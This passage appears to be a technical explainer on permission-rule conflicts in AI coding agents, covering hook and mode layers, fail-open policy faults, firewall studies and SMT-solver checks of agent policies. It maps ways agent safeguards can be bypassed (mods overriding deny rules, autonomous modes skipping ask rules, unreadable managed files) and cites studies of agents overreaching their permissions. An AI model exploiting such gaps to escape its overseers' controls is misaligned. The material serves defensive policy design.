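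In Gemini CLI, the result also depends on how the author writes R3. The `commandPrefix` field matches any command that starts with the given text, so the prefix `git push origin docs` also allows `git push origin docs --force`. An exact match needs a regular expression. Codex patterns are also prefixes, but in Codex R2 still blocks the longer command.

A Claude Code user can still get the intended decisions with a hook, a user-written program that runs before a tool call. The user would keep R1, drop R2 and R3, and write a hook that rejects every push except to `docs`. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for people who want to allow all shell commands except a few.

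File paths have a simpler solution. In Claude Code, the deny rule `Read(*.env)` covers all file names ending in `.env`, and a second entry, `Read(!sample.env)`, exempts `sample.env`. The exception must come after the rule it limits and in the same settings source, so order matters in this part of a deny-first system.

### Copying rules from one agent to another

A rule list for a last-match agent usually starts with a broad rule, followed by exceptions. One OpenCode example denies all skills (packaged instructions an agent can load) and then allows one. A deny-first agent with the same rules would block every skill, including the exception. OpenCode also suggests a rule that asks before every shell command, followed by one that allows `git status *`. With those two rules, Claude Code would still ask before running `git status`, whereas Docker Agent would allow it.

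Users notice these mistakes because the agent refuses harmless work or interrupts them. Copying rules from Claude Code to OpenCode can silently remove protection. A Claude Code settings file keeps deny, ask and allow rules in three separate lists, and the sample policy in Soldani's handbook gives them in that order. If someone copies the five example rules from such a file into OpenCode in the same order, the result is R2, R4, R1, R3, R5. R1 then comes after R2 and allows every push, and R5 comes after R4 and exposes the secrets folder. OpenCode reports no error because the list is valid.

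When rules are moved to a last-match agent, where the last matching rule wins, the safe order depends on which agent they came from. Rules from Claude Code or Codex should be listed in the order allow, ask, deny, and rules from Docker Agent or Azure SRE Agent in the order ask, allow, deny. No fixed order works for moving rules from a last-match agent to a deny-first agent, where a matching deny rule always wins, so any exception to a deny has to be written into that rule's own condition.

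The default for unmatched commands also needs translating. `npm test` matches none of the five rules, so Claude Code asks the user before running it in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions. OpenCode runs it because its built-in rule allows everything. A translated list therefore needs a catch-all ask rule at the top.

Even identical patterns can match different calls, depending on the agent, the rule's effect and the settings file that contains the rule. A single star matches across folder boundaries in OpenCode but stops at a slash in Claude Code's file rules. In Claude Code, `src/**` in an allow rule covers only the `src` folder in the current directory, but in a deny rule it covers `src` folders at any depth below that directory. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a project's settings refers to the project's `secrets` folder, but in the user's settings it refers to a folder inside `~/.claude`.

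### What decides before and after the rules

Rules are one layer among several. Anthropic documents six steps for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs on Claude Code. Suppose an agent in the default mode requests `git push origin docs` under R1 to R3, and a hook approves the request.

1. **Hooks.** A hook can reject the call at once, but its approval does not skip the next two steps.
2. **Deny rules.** R2 matches, so Claude Code blocks the push and the process ends.
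3. **Ask rules.** If R2 were an ask rule, the call would go from here to the developer's callback, a function that approves or refuses it.
4. **Permission mode.** If R2 did not exist, the call would get this far. The default mode passes it on, while the mode `bypassPermissions` would approve it.
5. **Allow rules.** R1 matches, and the push runs.
6. **Callback.** This function decides calls that are still open, such as `npm test`. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code denies them instead.

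The mode comes before the allow rules, so it can make them irrelevant. If C is the set of all calls, `bypassPermissions` allows C ∖ (D ∪ K), apart from a short list of actions that no mode approves by itself. If a developer allows only the `Read` tool and then selects this mode, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands. According to Soldani, interactive sessions in recent versions usually start in auto mode. In that mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, so the default for many calls is a model's judgement rather than a fixed decision.

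Docker Agent labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and its modes treat these labels differently. The `balanced` mode runs safe calls and asks about the rest, `restricted` runs safe calls and denies the rest, and `autonomous` runs everything. All three modes override ask rules in a configuration file, but not ask rules that a user sets during a session. Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode approves calls that match an ask rule. In both products, a call can match an ask rule and still run without a person seeing it.

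Claude Code applies ask rules even in `bypassPermissions` mode, with an exception for sandboxed commands. When the sandbox is on, it normally skips an ask rule for the whole shell tool but still prompts if the rule is for `git push *`.

Hooks differ most in Azure SRE Agent, where a user-defined hook that returns allow overrides even a global deny. Only administrators can create such hooks, and the system logs every override. In Docker Agent, some hooks run before the rules and can block a call or require confirmation, while ordinary hooks receive only the calls that the mode would require the user to confirm. Docker's hooks can also rewrite a call's arguments, and the program then checks the new call against the rules again.

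In Claude Code, a mod, which is third-party code that runs inside the program, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, unless the machine has managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login. A proof that covers only the rules would not account for these approvals.

When a user chooses "don't ask again", the agent saves an approval. Claude Code and Codex store it as an allow rule, which cannot cancel a deny or ask rule under their conflict rules. In a last-match agent, a saved rule at the end of the list would override every deny before it. OpenCode avoids this by never letting saved approvals override a configured deny. In Gemini CLI, where an approval applies depends on the mode in which the user gives it. An approval given in the read-only `plan` mode applies in all modes, but one given in the default mode does not apply in `plan`.

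Project files pose another problem because a stranger may have written them. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them, but it applies the deny and ask rules immediately. Codex loads none of a project's rules, including prohibitions, until the user trusts the project.

### Which guarantees hold across the layers

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, turned questions of this kind into invariants, statements that should hold whatever the agent does. A harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls. Joshi built one, called Crewroom, and tried ten others by hand. In the November 2026 paper, a "Tested" invariant has passed a test in Crewroom, and an "Open" one is unresolved or false there. Six of them concern which calls may run without approval:

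| Invariant | Status |
|---|---|
| Deny rules and other hard refusals come before the mode, hooks, automatic checks and approval requests | Open |
| No later layer turns a refusal or an ask rule into an allow | Tested |
| A project's allow rules take effect only after the user trusts the folder | Tested |
| Allow rules from another tool's files never run a command without asking | Tested |
| The harness saves approvals only where the model cannot write | Tested |
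| A command runs without approval only if the checker reads it exactly as the shell will | Open |

Both open invariants failed in Crewroom during Joshi's own assessment, and the paper withholds the details. Joshi proposes testing the order of the layers with every combination of rule type, mode, hook answer and danger warning, to check that the strongest refusal always wins. The paper also lists ways the order can go wrong, such as an old "always allow" overriding a newer deny rule.

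The evidence is thin because one person built the harness, wrote the invariants and scored the results, and most of the tests used scripted replies instead of a real model.

The invariants are still useful for comparing documented designs. Azure SRE Agent breaks the first, because a hook can approve a call before the program checks the deny rules. Its Autonomous mode and Docker Agent's `autonomous` mode break the second, because both can turn an ask into an allow. Claude Code's hooks satisfy the second invariant, but a mod can break it on an unmanaged machine.

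### When a policy file is broken

A program that cannot read part of its policy can stop, fall back on something stricter or carry on without the missing part. Claude Code does all three with managed settings, depending on the fault. Soldani lists the cases, which include these:

| Fault in the managed settings | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The file is not valid JSON | refuses to start |
| The operating system refuses access to the only source | starts every session without the policy |
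| The only source is unreadable for another reason, such as a disk error | exits at startup |
| The deny or ask list is invalid as a whole | withholds the allow rules beside it |
| One rule is malformed | skips that rule and warns |

The second and last faults can leave calls unblocked. If an administrator sets the file's access rights too tightly, the effect is the same as having no policy, and the only sign is a line in the diagnostic output. A malformed deny rule also blocks nothing, but the program gives a warning.

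When the whole deny list is invalid, Claude Code withholds the allow rules, which is safer because the policy then can't grant anything without its restrictions. It handles a user's or project's settings file less safely. If the file's JSON is invalid, Claude Code rejects the whole file, including the deny rules as well as the allow rules.

Some deny rules load but have no effect. Claude Code accepts the rule `Grep(docs/**)`, for example, but the rule does not stop a search of that folder because the program checks searches against `Read` rules. A hook that crashes can also let through the call it was meant to check. Anthropic documents that exit code 2 blocks a call, but by default other error codes do not.

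Gemini CLI ignores the policies in the administrator's standard folder if the folder has the wrong owner or if ordinary users can write to it. This prevents a user from adding rules with the highest priority, but it also disables the administrator's deny rules. Policies in a project's own folder, including deny rules, currently have no effect.

Other products handle invalid configurations more strictly. Docker Agent reports an error and does not load a configuration that names an unknown safety mode. Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, switches to a restricted configuration and shows a banner if its managed file is invalid, according to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*. But if the file is missing, the agent runs as if no organisation managed it, so deleting the file removes its protection.

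OpenAI's Codex can catch some mistakes before a rule takes effect. A rule's author can list commands that the rule should match and others that it should not, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. The examples test one rule at a time, so R1, R2 and R3 could each pass while the policy still blocked the push to `docs`. A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, tests a command against one or more rule files and reports the matching rules and the strictest decision.

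## What mistakes do people make with conflicting rules?

In the example policy, R3 allows the push to `docs`, but R3 has no effect in Claude Code because R2 denies every push. The file loads without an error, and the policy's author learns of the mistake only when the agent refuses the push. Researchers who studied firewalls, which permit or block network traffic according to a list of rules, named this defect and several related ones. Most firewalls apply the first matching rule, according to *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), so they are first-applicable systems.

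### Rules that do nothing and rules that depend on order

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) classified defects by comparing two rules at a time. In the table, "the earlier rule" means the one higher in a first-applicable list, and the examples use R1 to R5 in their written order.

| Defect | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
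| Shadowing | The earlier rule matches every call that the later one matches, and their effects differ | R1 shadows R2 |
| Redundancy | The earlier rule matches every call that the later one matches, and their effects are the same | R1 makes R3 redundant |
| Generalisation | The later rule matches every call that the earlier one matches and others too, and their effects differ | R5 generalises R4 |
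| Correlation | The rules share some calls, each also matches calls that the other does not, and their effects differ | none |

An earlier rule can also be redundant if a broader rule below it has the same effect and no rule between them gives a different decision for any call they both match.

Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing and redundancy as errors. They treat generalisation and correlation only as warnings, because the person who wrote the policy may have intended them. For example, R4 followed by R5 is the normal way to write an exception in a first-applicable list.

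Adding a rule R6 that denies `* --force` would create a correlation with R1. The command `git clean --force`, which deletes files that git does not track, matches both rules. It runs if R1 comes first and is denied if R6 comes first. Neither rule contains the other, since `git status` matches only R1 and `npm install --force` matches only R6.

A firewall rule can also be irrelevant, meaning it matches no traffic that could reach the firewall. In Claude Code, a `Grep(docs/**)` deny rule has a similar fault because it loads but blocks nothing.

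Comparing rules in pairs misses some useless rules. Suppose one rule denies refunds under $100, a second denies refunds of $100 or more, and a third allows refunds for gold customers. Neither deny rule alone covers every call the third rule allows, but together they do, so the third rule never decides a call. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist, can compare a rule with all the others at once.

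*Misconfiguration Management* blames the first-match strategy for shadowing and redundancy, but other conflict rules also leave some rules with nothing to do. An author could delete these rules from the example without changing any decision:

| Conflict rule | Rules that do nothing |
|---|---|
| deny-overrides | R3 |
| permit-overrides | R2, R3, R4 |
| first-applicable | R2, R3 |
| last-match | R4 |
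| most-specific-wins | none |

Under deny-overrides, a deny rule can disable an allow rule but not the reverse, so an unintended conflict makes the agent refuse too much, and users notice. Under permit-overrides and in ordered lists, an allow rule can disable a deny rule without any visible sign.

### How often administrators make these mistakes

Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules for a given set of security requirements. One exercise used a single firewall and averaged 40 rules, and the other used a network of three firewalls and averaged 90. The researchers' tool then counted defects as a share of all rules:

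| Administrator's experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| expert | about 8% | about 18% |
| intermediate | about 13% | about 26% |
| beginner | about 27% | about 39% |

Defects can also occur between firewalls. One firewall may block traffic that the next would accept, or let through traffic that the next one blocks. Redundant rules were common at every level of experience. Twelve people are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the tool also found defects that people had missed when they read the rules of working firewalls at a university and several companies.

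Two surveys by Avishai Wool, a firewall researcher, cover a different kind of mistake in real configurations. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 rule sets from Check Point firewalls for 12 errors, such as letting any network service in from outside. Nine of the errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) checked 84 rule sets, 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco, for a new list of 36 errors. More than 60 percent of these firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42 percent let in Microsoft's NetBIOS services, which several internet worms had used to spread.

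The larger rule sets had more errors. For Check Point, Wool measured complexity as

FC = rules × network interfaces + network objects,

where an object is a named address or group of addresses that the rules can refer to. A fitted line gave roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 errors, or 14 of the 36 at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Newer software versions did not have fewer errors.

Wool's surveys counted risky permissions, so they don't measure how often rules shadow or otherwise conflict with each other. They may also overstate how common risky permissions are, because the samples came from organisations that were paying for an audit or for audit software. The 2004 survey counted every outgoing rule with the destination "any" as an error, though Wool noted that such a rule can be safe if other rules block the unwanted traffic. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether such a rule is safe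 without checking for other rules that conflict with it.

### An experiment with two conflict rules

Unlike the firewall studies, *More than skin deep*, by Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011), compared rules for resolving conflicts. It tested them on file permissions with 54 participants. Their technical report, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (2009), describes the tasks and results in detail.

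In Windows, a file rule allows or denies access for a user or a group. If two rules conflict, the one for the more specific file or folder wins. If they cover the same file and differ only in the user or group, the deny rule wins. The researchers' alternative also lets a rule for one user beat a rule for a group. The deny rule then wins only when neither rule is more specific overall.

The participants were science, engineering and mathematics students who had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. One group of 18 used the normal Windows interface and conflict rule. Two other groups of 18 used a grid that showed the actual decision for each user and file as a coloured square. One of these groups used the Windows rule and the other used the specificity rule.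 The training did not explain how either rule worked.

The table gives the share of participants who reached the required permissions without making other changes:

| Task | Goal | Grid, specificity rule | Grid, Windows rule | Normal Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | keep a user's access despite a group's deny rule | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | make a group's deny rule override a user's access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
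| Lance | block a user from a folder although a group rule allows one file in it | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | give access in a conflict like Lance's | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | give a user access when one of their groups has it and another is denied | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | the same as Jana, with other names and files | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

Changing the conflict rule within the grid raised overall accuracy by 28.7 percentage points, while the grid alone added 8.4. The difference between the two conflict rules was statistically significant in every task except Adria.

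In the first four tasks, one of the conflict rules already gives the required decision, so part of the result follows from the design. The Jana and Pablo tasks are more informative because both rules initially give the wrong decision. Under the specificity rule, clicking Jana's red square added a rule for Jana alone and turned the square green. Under the Windows rule, the square stayed red. The participant then had to remove the group's deny rule, which could give other members access, or take Jana out of the group, which could change her access to other files.

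In the Jana task, as in the push to `docs`, someone adds a specific allow rule to make an exception to a prohibition, but the prohibition still overrides it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that users of deny-first agents will write rules like R3 and assume they work.

The experiment by Reeder and colleagues does not show that agents should adopt specificity. They balanced the tasks between the two conflict rules and had no data on how often each kind occurs in practice. They also scored a file left open and a file wrongly blocked as equal failures, although the first may matter far more when an agent can publish code. The experiment used folders, which nest inside one another, while shell patterns can partly overlap. It also had no ask rules or ordered lists, so it provides no evidence on which of those designs people handle best.

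### Prohibitions that no permission rule can express

Developers also write prohibitions for coding agents in prose. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 written instructions from 83 open-source projects and surveyed 99 developers. In the survey, 77.78 percent of developers said they changed instructions mainly to correct the model's errors, and they typically added a new prohibition instead of editing an old one. In the projects' histories, however, most changes added or enriched context. If people maintain permission files as the surveyed developers describe, overlapping rules will build up, and in a deny-first agent each new prohibition may disable an older exception.

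*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written security rules could become settings. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for words such as "must", "never" and "do not" and found 4,661 passages. A language model judged 870 of them to be security rules and matched 144 of those (16.6 percent) to a control built into Claude Code. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. When a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions, the estimate fell to 4.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2.6 to 6.7 percent).

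The model accepted too many matches because it matched on any command or path that a permission rule could block and ignored the rest of the sentence. "Do not run rails credentials" corresponds exactly to a deny rule for that command, but no rule corresponds exactly to an instruction to run `npm publish` only when cutting a release. A deny rule would also block releases, and an ask rule would interrupt every one. This is another exception that cannot take effect, because no pattern on the command can distinguish a release from any other use of the command.

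Despite the low figure, the other rules may still be protected, because Yan excluded hooks, which need code, and could not see whether teams enforced the rules elsewhere. In a separate check of 50 complete files, the keyword search found 63 of the 95 security rules, so the estimate covers only the kinds of rule it finds. The files came from a search limited to 1,000 results and are not a random sample. On a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model's estimate was 25.1 percent, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

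Instruction files can also lead an agent to use more access than its task needs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, present a system that tests for this by experiment. A language model first translates an instruction file into a list of permissions, such as reading one file or connecting to one server. This step can introduce errors of its own. Aletheia then runs the agent on a task with all the permissions, and again with each permission removed in turn. It calls a permission p unnecessary if

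- the agent's work passes the same tests with and without p, and
- A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C), where C is the full configuration and C⁻ᵖ is the configuration without p.

The second condition covers overlapping permissions. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing a separate permission to read one file in it changes nothing, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needed that file. The test also gives little evidence about the effect of removing several permissions together. An agent with two editing tools may still work after losing either one, but not after losing both. Duplicate deny rules raise the same problem, since someone editing the policy can safely delete either copy but not both.

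Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in a test set and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Every run used the same model and the same small task, renaming a Python function. That task needs almost no extra access, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to work that needs network access or credentials. The permission language has only allow rules, so the experiment covers redundancy but not conflicts between allow and deny rules.

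### Should a specific exception beat a prohibition?

The main argument for deny-overrides is that no allow rule, whoever adds it, can cancel a prohibition. The drawback is that exceptions stop working. A Claude Code user who wants to allow the push to `docs` can replace R2 with a hook, but deleting R2 is quicker and allows every push. Reeder and colleagues warn that frustrated people may set more permissive policies than they need, though their experiment did not measure this.

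Some people start with broad permissions. The Claude Code settings in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) allow every shell command so that the agent can work without manual approval, then deny `curl`, `wget`, `fetch` and the built-in web tools to block web access. Deny-overrides applies these rules as intended, but they still allow any program missing from the deny list, such as a Python script that downloads a page. The sandbox would have to block that script.

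Claude Code can ignore a mistyped deny list, so the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises administrators to list the permitted tool servers instead of the forbidden ones when a restriction must hold despite a typo.

Specificity makes exceptions easy, but it also preserves exceptions that people have forgotten. If an administrator denies access to a group, any member with an older personal allow rule keeps access. The Kent task had this structure, and only half of the participants with the specificity rule completed it. Reeder and colleagues consider the risk slight for many applications if the interface shows the actual decisions, as their grid did. That is harder to do for shell commands because there are infinitely many possible commands.

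With deny as the tie-breaker, specificity handles the example well even after R6 is added, since it allows the push to `docs` and blocks `git clean --force`. But when patterns partly overlap, broadening an allow rule can block commands it used to allow. Suppose a policy denies `git push *` and allows `git push origin *`. The allow rule is narrower, so pushes to `origin` run. If the author widens it to `git * origin *` to permit fetching as well, neither rule contains the other, so the deny rule wins and blocks pushes to `origin`.

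Changing R2 to an ask rule would let the push to `docs` run with approval, but the rule's protection would then depend on how people answer the prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules of allow, ask or never for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose ask for 114 of their 140 rules.

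Participants with standing rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the other two groups. Their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually, and 14.5 points lower than that of an automatic reviewer. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the standing rules, 133 went ahead because the participant approved them. Each action fell under at most one rule, so the experiment did not test conflicts, and the three set-ups differed in several ways. The results are still a reason to keep a firm deny on pushes to `main` and write the exception for `docs` into its condition, wherever the agent's rule language permits that.

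## How does an SMT solver check a permission policy?

An SMT solver checks a policy by treating the tool call as an unknown. The user states a property, such as "the agent cannot push to `main`", and the solver searches for a counterexample, which is a call that the policy allows and that breaks the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible call.

### Satisfiability

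A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. In the simplest case, every variable is either true or false. For example, "a and not b" is satisfiable because it is true when a is true and b is false, but "a and not a" is unsatisfiable. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether such a formula, often with many thousands of variables, is satisfiable.

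The shell rules of the example need three variables: g for "this is a git command", p for "this is a push" and d for "this is the push to `docs`". Under deny-overrides, the policy allows a command if

(g ∨ d) ∧ ¬p

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find out whether any push can run, the user adds "∧ p" to the formula. The result requires p to be both false and true, so it is unsatisfiable and no push can run.

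A SAT solver treats g, p and d as unrelated, which can lead to wrong answers. Under first-applicable, R2 decides a call only if it is a push and R1 does not match it, which gives the formula p ∧ ¬g. A SAT solver finds a solution, a push that is not a git command. No such command exists, so the user has to add the fact that every push is a git command. Numbers and times cause the same difficulty. Turkmen, den Hartog and colleagues (2015) point out in *Analysis of XACML Policies with SMT* that SAT solvers have no direct way to reason about a condition such as "the request came after 13:20".

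SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular kinds of data, such as strings and integers. A variable can then hold the text of a command, and the solver can prove that any text starting with `git push ` also starts with `git `. It can also prove that the allow rule in the earlier refund example never takes effect, because every amount is either under $100 or at least $100, and the two deny rules together cover both cases.

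To prove that a statement is always true, the user has the solver search for a case in which it is false. A formula is valid, meaning true for all values of its variables, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

### Turning a policy into a formula

The method has five steps:

1. Represent an arbitrary tool call by variables, one for the tool's name and one for each argument.
2. Translate each rule into a formula that is true exactly for the calls the rule matches.
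3. Combine these formulas according to the conflict rule, to get a formula F(P) that is true exactly for the calls in A(P).
4. Add the negation of the property.
5. Ask the solver for a solution.

The third step uses the set formulas for the conflict rules, replacing the union of two sets with "or" and the removal of a set with "and not". Let r₁ to rₙ be the formulas for rules R₁ to Rₙ, and let the default be deny or ask.

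| Conflict rule | P allows a call if |
|---|---|
| deny-overrides | at least one allow rule's formula is true and every deny rule's formula is false |
| permit-overrides | at least one allow rule's formula is true |
| first-applicable | rᵢ ∧ ¬r₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬rᵢ₋₁ is true for some allow rule Rᵢ |
| last-match | rᵢ ∧ ¬rᵢ₊₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬rₙ is true for some allow rule Rᵢ |

In an agent where ask beats allow, such as Claude Code, the first row must also require every ask rule's formula to be false.

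Progent (Shi et al.) applies this method to agents. It writes a separate formula for each tool, so the only variables are that tool's arguments, and passes each formula to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The conditions can compare numbers, test the length of a list or match text against a regular expression.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) translates a pattern with one or two stars into conditions on how the text starts, what it contains and how it ends. The translation also has to prevent these pieces from overlapping. For example, `git * main` doesn't match `git main`, which has one space where the pattern has two, even though that text starts with `git ` and ends with ` main`. Patterns with more stars, such as `a*b*c*d`, also fix the order of the middle pieces, so the paper translates them into regular expressions.

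### The example in a solver's input language

Most SMT solvers read a standard language, SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before the values it applies to. This fragment asks whether the example policy allows any command that starts with `git push ` under deny-overrides:

```
(declare-const c String)
(define-fun r1 () Bool
  (or (= c "git") (str.prefixof "git " c)))
(define-fun r2 () Bool
  (or (= c "git push") (str.prefixof "git push " c)))
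(define-fun r3 () Bool
  (= c "git push origin docs"))
(define-fun allowed () Bool
  (and (or r1 r3) (not r2)))
(assert allowed)
(assert (str.prefixof "git push " c))
(check-sat)
```

The first line declares an unknown command c. The next three definitions translate the rules. R1 and R2 each need two cases because their patterns also match the bare commands. The definition of `allowed` applies deny-overrides, and the two `assert` lines state what a counterexample must satisfy.

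The solver returns `unsat` because the last assertion makes r2 true, while `allowed` requires it to be false. So under deny-overrides, the policy allows no command that starts with `git push `.

For first-applicable, only the definition of `allowed` changes:

```
(define-fun allowed () Bool
  (ite r1 true (ite r2 false r3)))
```

Here `ite` means "if, then, else". If R1 matches, the policy allows the call. If R2 matches and R1 does not, the policy does not allow it. If neither matches, R3 determines the result. The solver now returns `sat`, and the command `(get-model)` makes it print a solution. One solution is `git push origin main`, which R1 allows before R2 can apply. A solver may return any solution, including an odd-looking one such as `git push ` with nothing after the space.

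The user can also ask whether R3 ever decides a call. Under deny-overrides, this requires a command that R3 matches and R2 does not:

```
(assert r3)
(assert (not r2))
```

The solver returns `unsat` because the only command R3 matches starts with `git push `. Under first-applicable, the user adds `(assert (not r1))`, and the solver again returns `unsat`. Under last-match, `(assert r3)` is enough because R3 is the last shell rule, and the solver returns `git push origin docs`.

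R4 denies reading the secrets folder, and R5 allows reading any file. Let f be the file's path, so that r4 is "f starts with `secrets/`" and r5 is true for every path. Under last-match, the solver can find an allowed path that starts with `secrets/`, such as `secrets/key`, so R5 overrides R4. The formula r4 ∧ ¬r5 has no solution, so R4 never decides a call. If the policy author moves R5 above R4, the same search returns `unsat`.

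### Other questions about a policy

The same method answers the common questions about rules and policies. In this table, r and r′ are the formulas for rules R and R′.

| Question | Formula to solve | If there is no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Do R and R′, which have different effects, conflict? | r ∧ r′ | they never conflict |
| Does Rᵢ ever decide a call under first-applicable? | rᵢ ∧ ¬r₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬rᵢ₋₁ | Rᵢ is shadowed |
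| Does allow rule R ever take effect under deny-overrides? | r, and not the formula of any deny rule | deny rules disable R completely |
| Does P allow any call? | F(P) | P allows nothing |
| Does P deny or ask about any call? | ¬F(P) | P allows everything |
| Does P allow a call that Q does not? | F(P) ∧ ¬F(Q) | A(P) ⊆ A(Q) |
| Do P and Q allow different calls? | (F(P) ∧ ¬F(Q)) ∨ (F(Q) ∧ ¬F(P)) | A(P) = A(Q) |

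Two policies that allow the same calls can still differ, because one may deny a call that requires approval under the other. Comparing all three outcomes (allow, deny and ask) requires a formula for each. Turkmen and colleagues write separate formulas for XACML's Permit, Deny and Indeterminate outcomes.

Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, found a policy on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) user forum that allowed nothing, because it let everyone read a storage folder and then denied everyone the same access. They collected 41 policies from these forums and expanded the set to 587 by making small automatic changes. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that 41 of the 587 allowed no requests. Most of the 587 are artificial variants, so this figure does not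 show how common the mistake is in practice.

The containment check in the sixth row is especially useful because people can state a property as a second policy, in a language they already know. Let Q allow every call that isn't a push, plus `git push origin docs`. If A(P) ⊆ A(Q), then P allows no other push. Backes and colleagues apply this to a university that wants people to read its computer science files only from its own network. The bounding policy allows reads from that network and all other actions from anywhere. If the real policy allows a request that the bounding policy does not, that request must be a read from outside the network.

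Another of their examples shows how a missing restriction can go unnoticed. One policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The solver proves that the second policy allows everything the first one does. When it checks the reverse, it finds requests that only the second policy allows. Because the deny rule covers only students, a stranger can read the whole folder, including the answers.

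### From XACML to cloud policies

Researchers developed these checks for XACML before Amazon applied them to its own policy language. *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) divides the requests of an XACML policy into those that lead to permission, denial, an error or no decision, and turns comparisons between policies into SAT problems. One of its examples lets people vote if they are at least 18 and have not yet voted. An age can be any integer, but a SAT formula has a fixed number of true-or-false variables, so the user had to limit the range of values.

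An analysis is sound if everything it proves is true of the policy, and complete if every violation it reports is real. The limit on values makes Hughes and Bultan's analysis unsound in general, since it can miss an error that occurs only outside the chosen range. It is also incomplete for some policies. When an XACML function was too complex to translate, they replaced it with a variable that could be either true or false, which can produce false alarms. They also simplified how the combining algorithms handle errors. For policies with finitely many cases and no complex functions, a large enough range makes the analysis both sound and complete.

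In *Analyzing Web Access Control Policies* (2007), Kolovski, Hendler and Parsia translated XACML into description logic, a restricted form of first-order logic in which a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others. Their translation covered more of XACML than true-or-false variables could. They could then use Pellet, an existing reasoning program, to compare policies and, as a new service, to find redundant ones.

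Turkmen and colleagues moved the analysis to SMT in 2015. In their main example, a customer may create a transaction only on weekdays between 08:00 and 18:00, and only with enough credit. One deny rule applies when

value + cost > credit.

A SAT encoding would have to reduce this comparison to a single true-or-false variable, without representing what it means, or list the possible amounts. An SMT solver can do the arithmetic and return specific amounts as a counterexample. A later version, *Formal analysis of XACML policies using SMT*, includes a query language for stating the properties to check.

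Amazon's Zelkova applies the method to policies that control access to data and services in AWS. These policies use deny-overrides with deny as the default, so F(P) is the deny-overrides formula from the worked example, with variables for who makes the request, the action, the resource and conditions such as the network address. Conditions can include ranges of network addresses, which Zelkova represents as sequences of bits.

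By 2018, AWS services were calling Zelkova from a few million to tens of millions of times a day. The web console for Amazon's S3 storage service used it to label each storage folder as public or not. AWS Config, which monitors settings, ran it whenever a policy changed. Amazon's security team also used it to scan the company's own accounts and automatically opened a ticket for each violation. When comparing two policies, Zelkova reported whether the first was more permissive, less permissive, equivalent or none of these. It did not yet return a specific request as a counterexample, but Backes and colleagues planned to add that feature.

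Some AWS services now use a feature called Block Public Access to refuse any policy that Zelkova finds to be public (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*). Other services only report such policies.

A request to AWS often depends on several policies, such as one attached to the user and another attached to the data. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built on top of Zelkova, that analyses these policies together. Analysing each policy separately and combining the answers does not work, as one of the paper's examples shows. Account 222 owns a folder of photos whose policy gives access to account 111. A second policy lets Ace, a role in account 111, read the folder. The folder's policy does not mention Ace, so a separate analysis finds that it does not allow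 Ace's request. AWS allows the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace. The tool therefore evaluates the folder's policy once for Ace and once for the account.

This newer tool received about two million requests a week when Barnett and colleagues described it. One Amazon security tool uses it to find everyone who can reach sensitive data such as payment and health records. Another service checks in advance whether a customer's policies would block its automatic set-up. Agent policies would need a similar model if several settings files or permission layers affect the same call, because the formula must describe how the program combines them.

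### Counting what a policy allows

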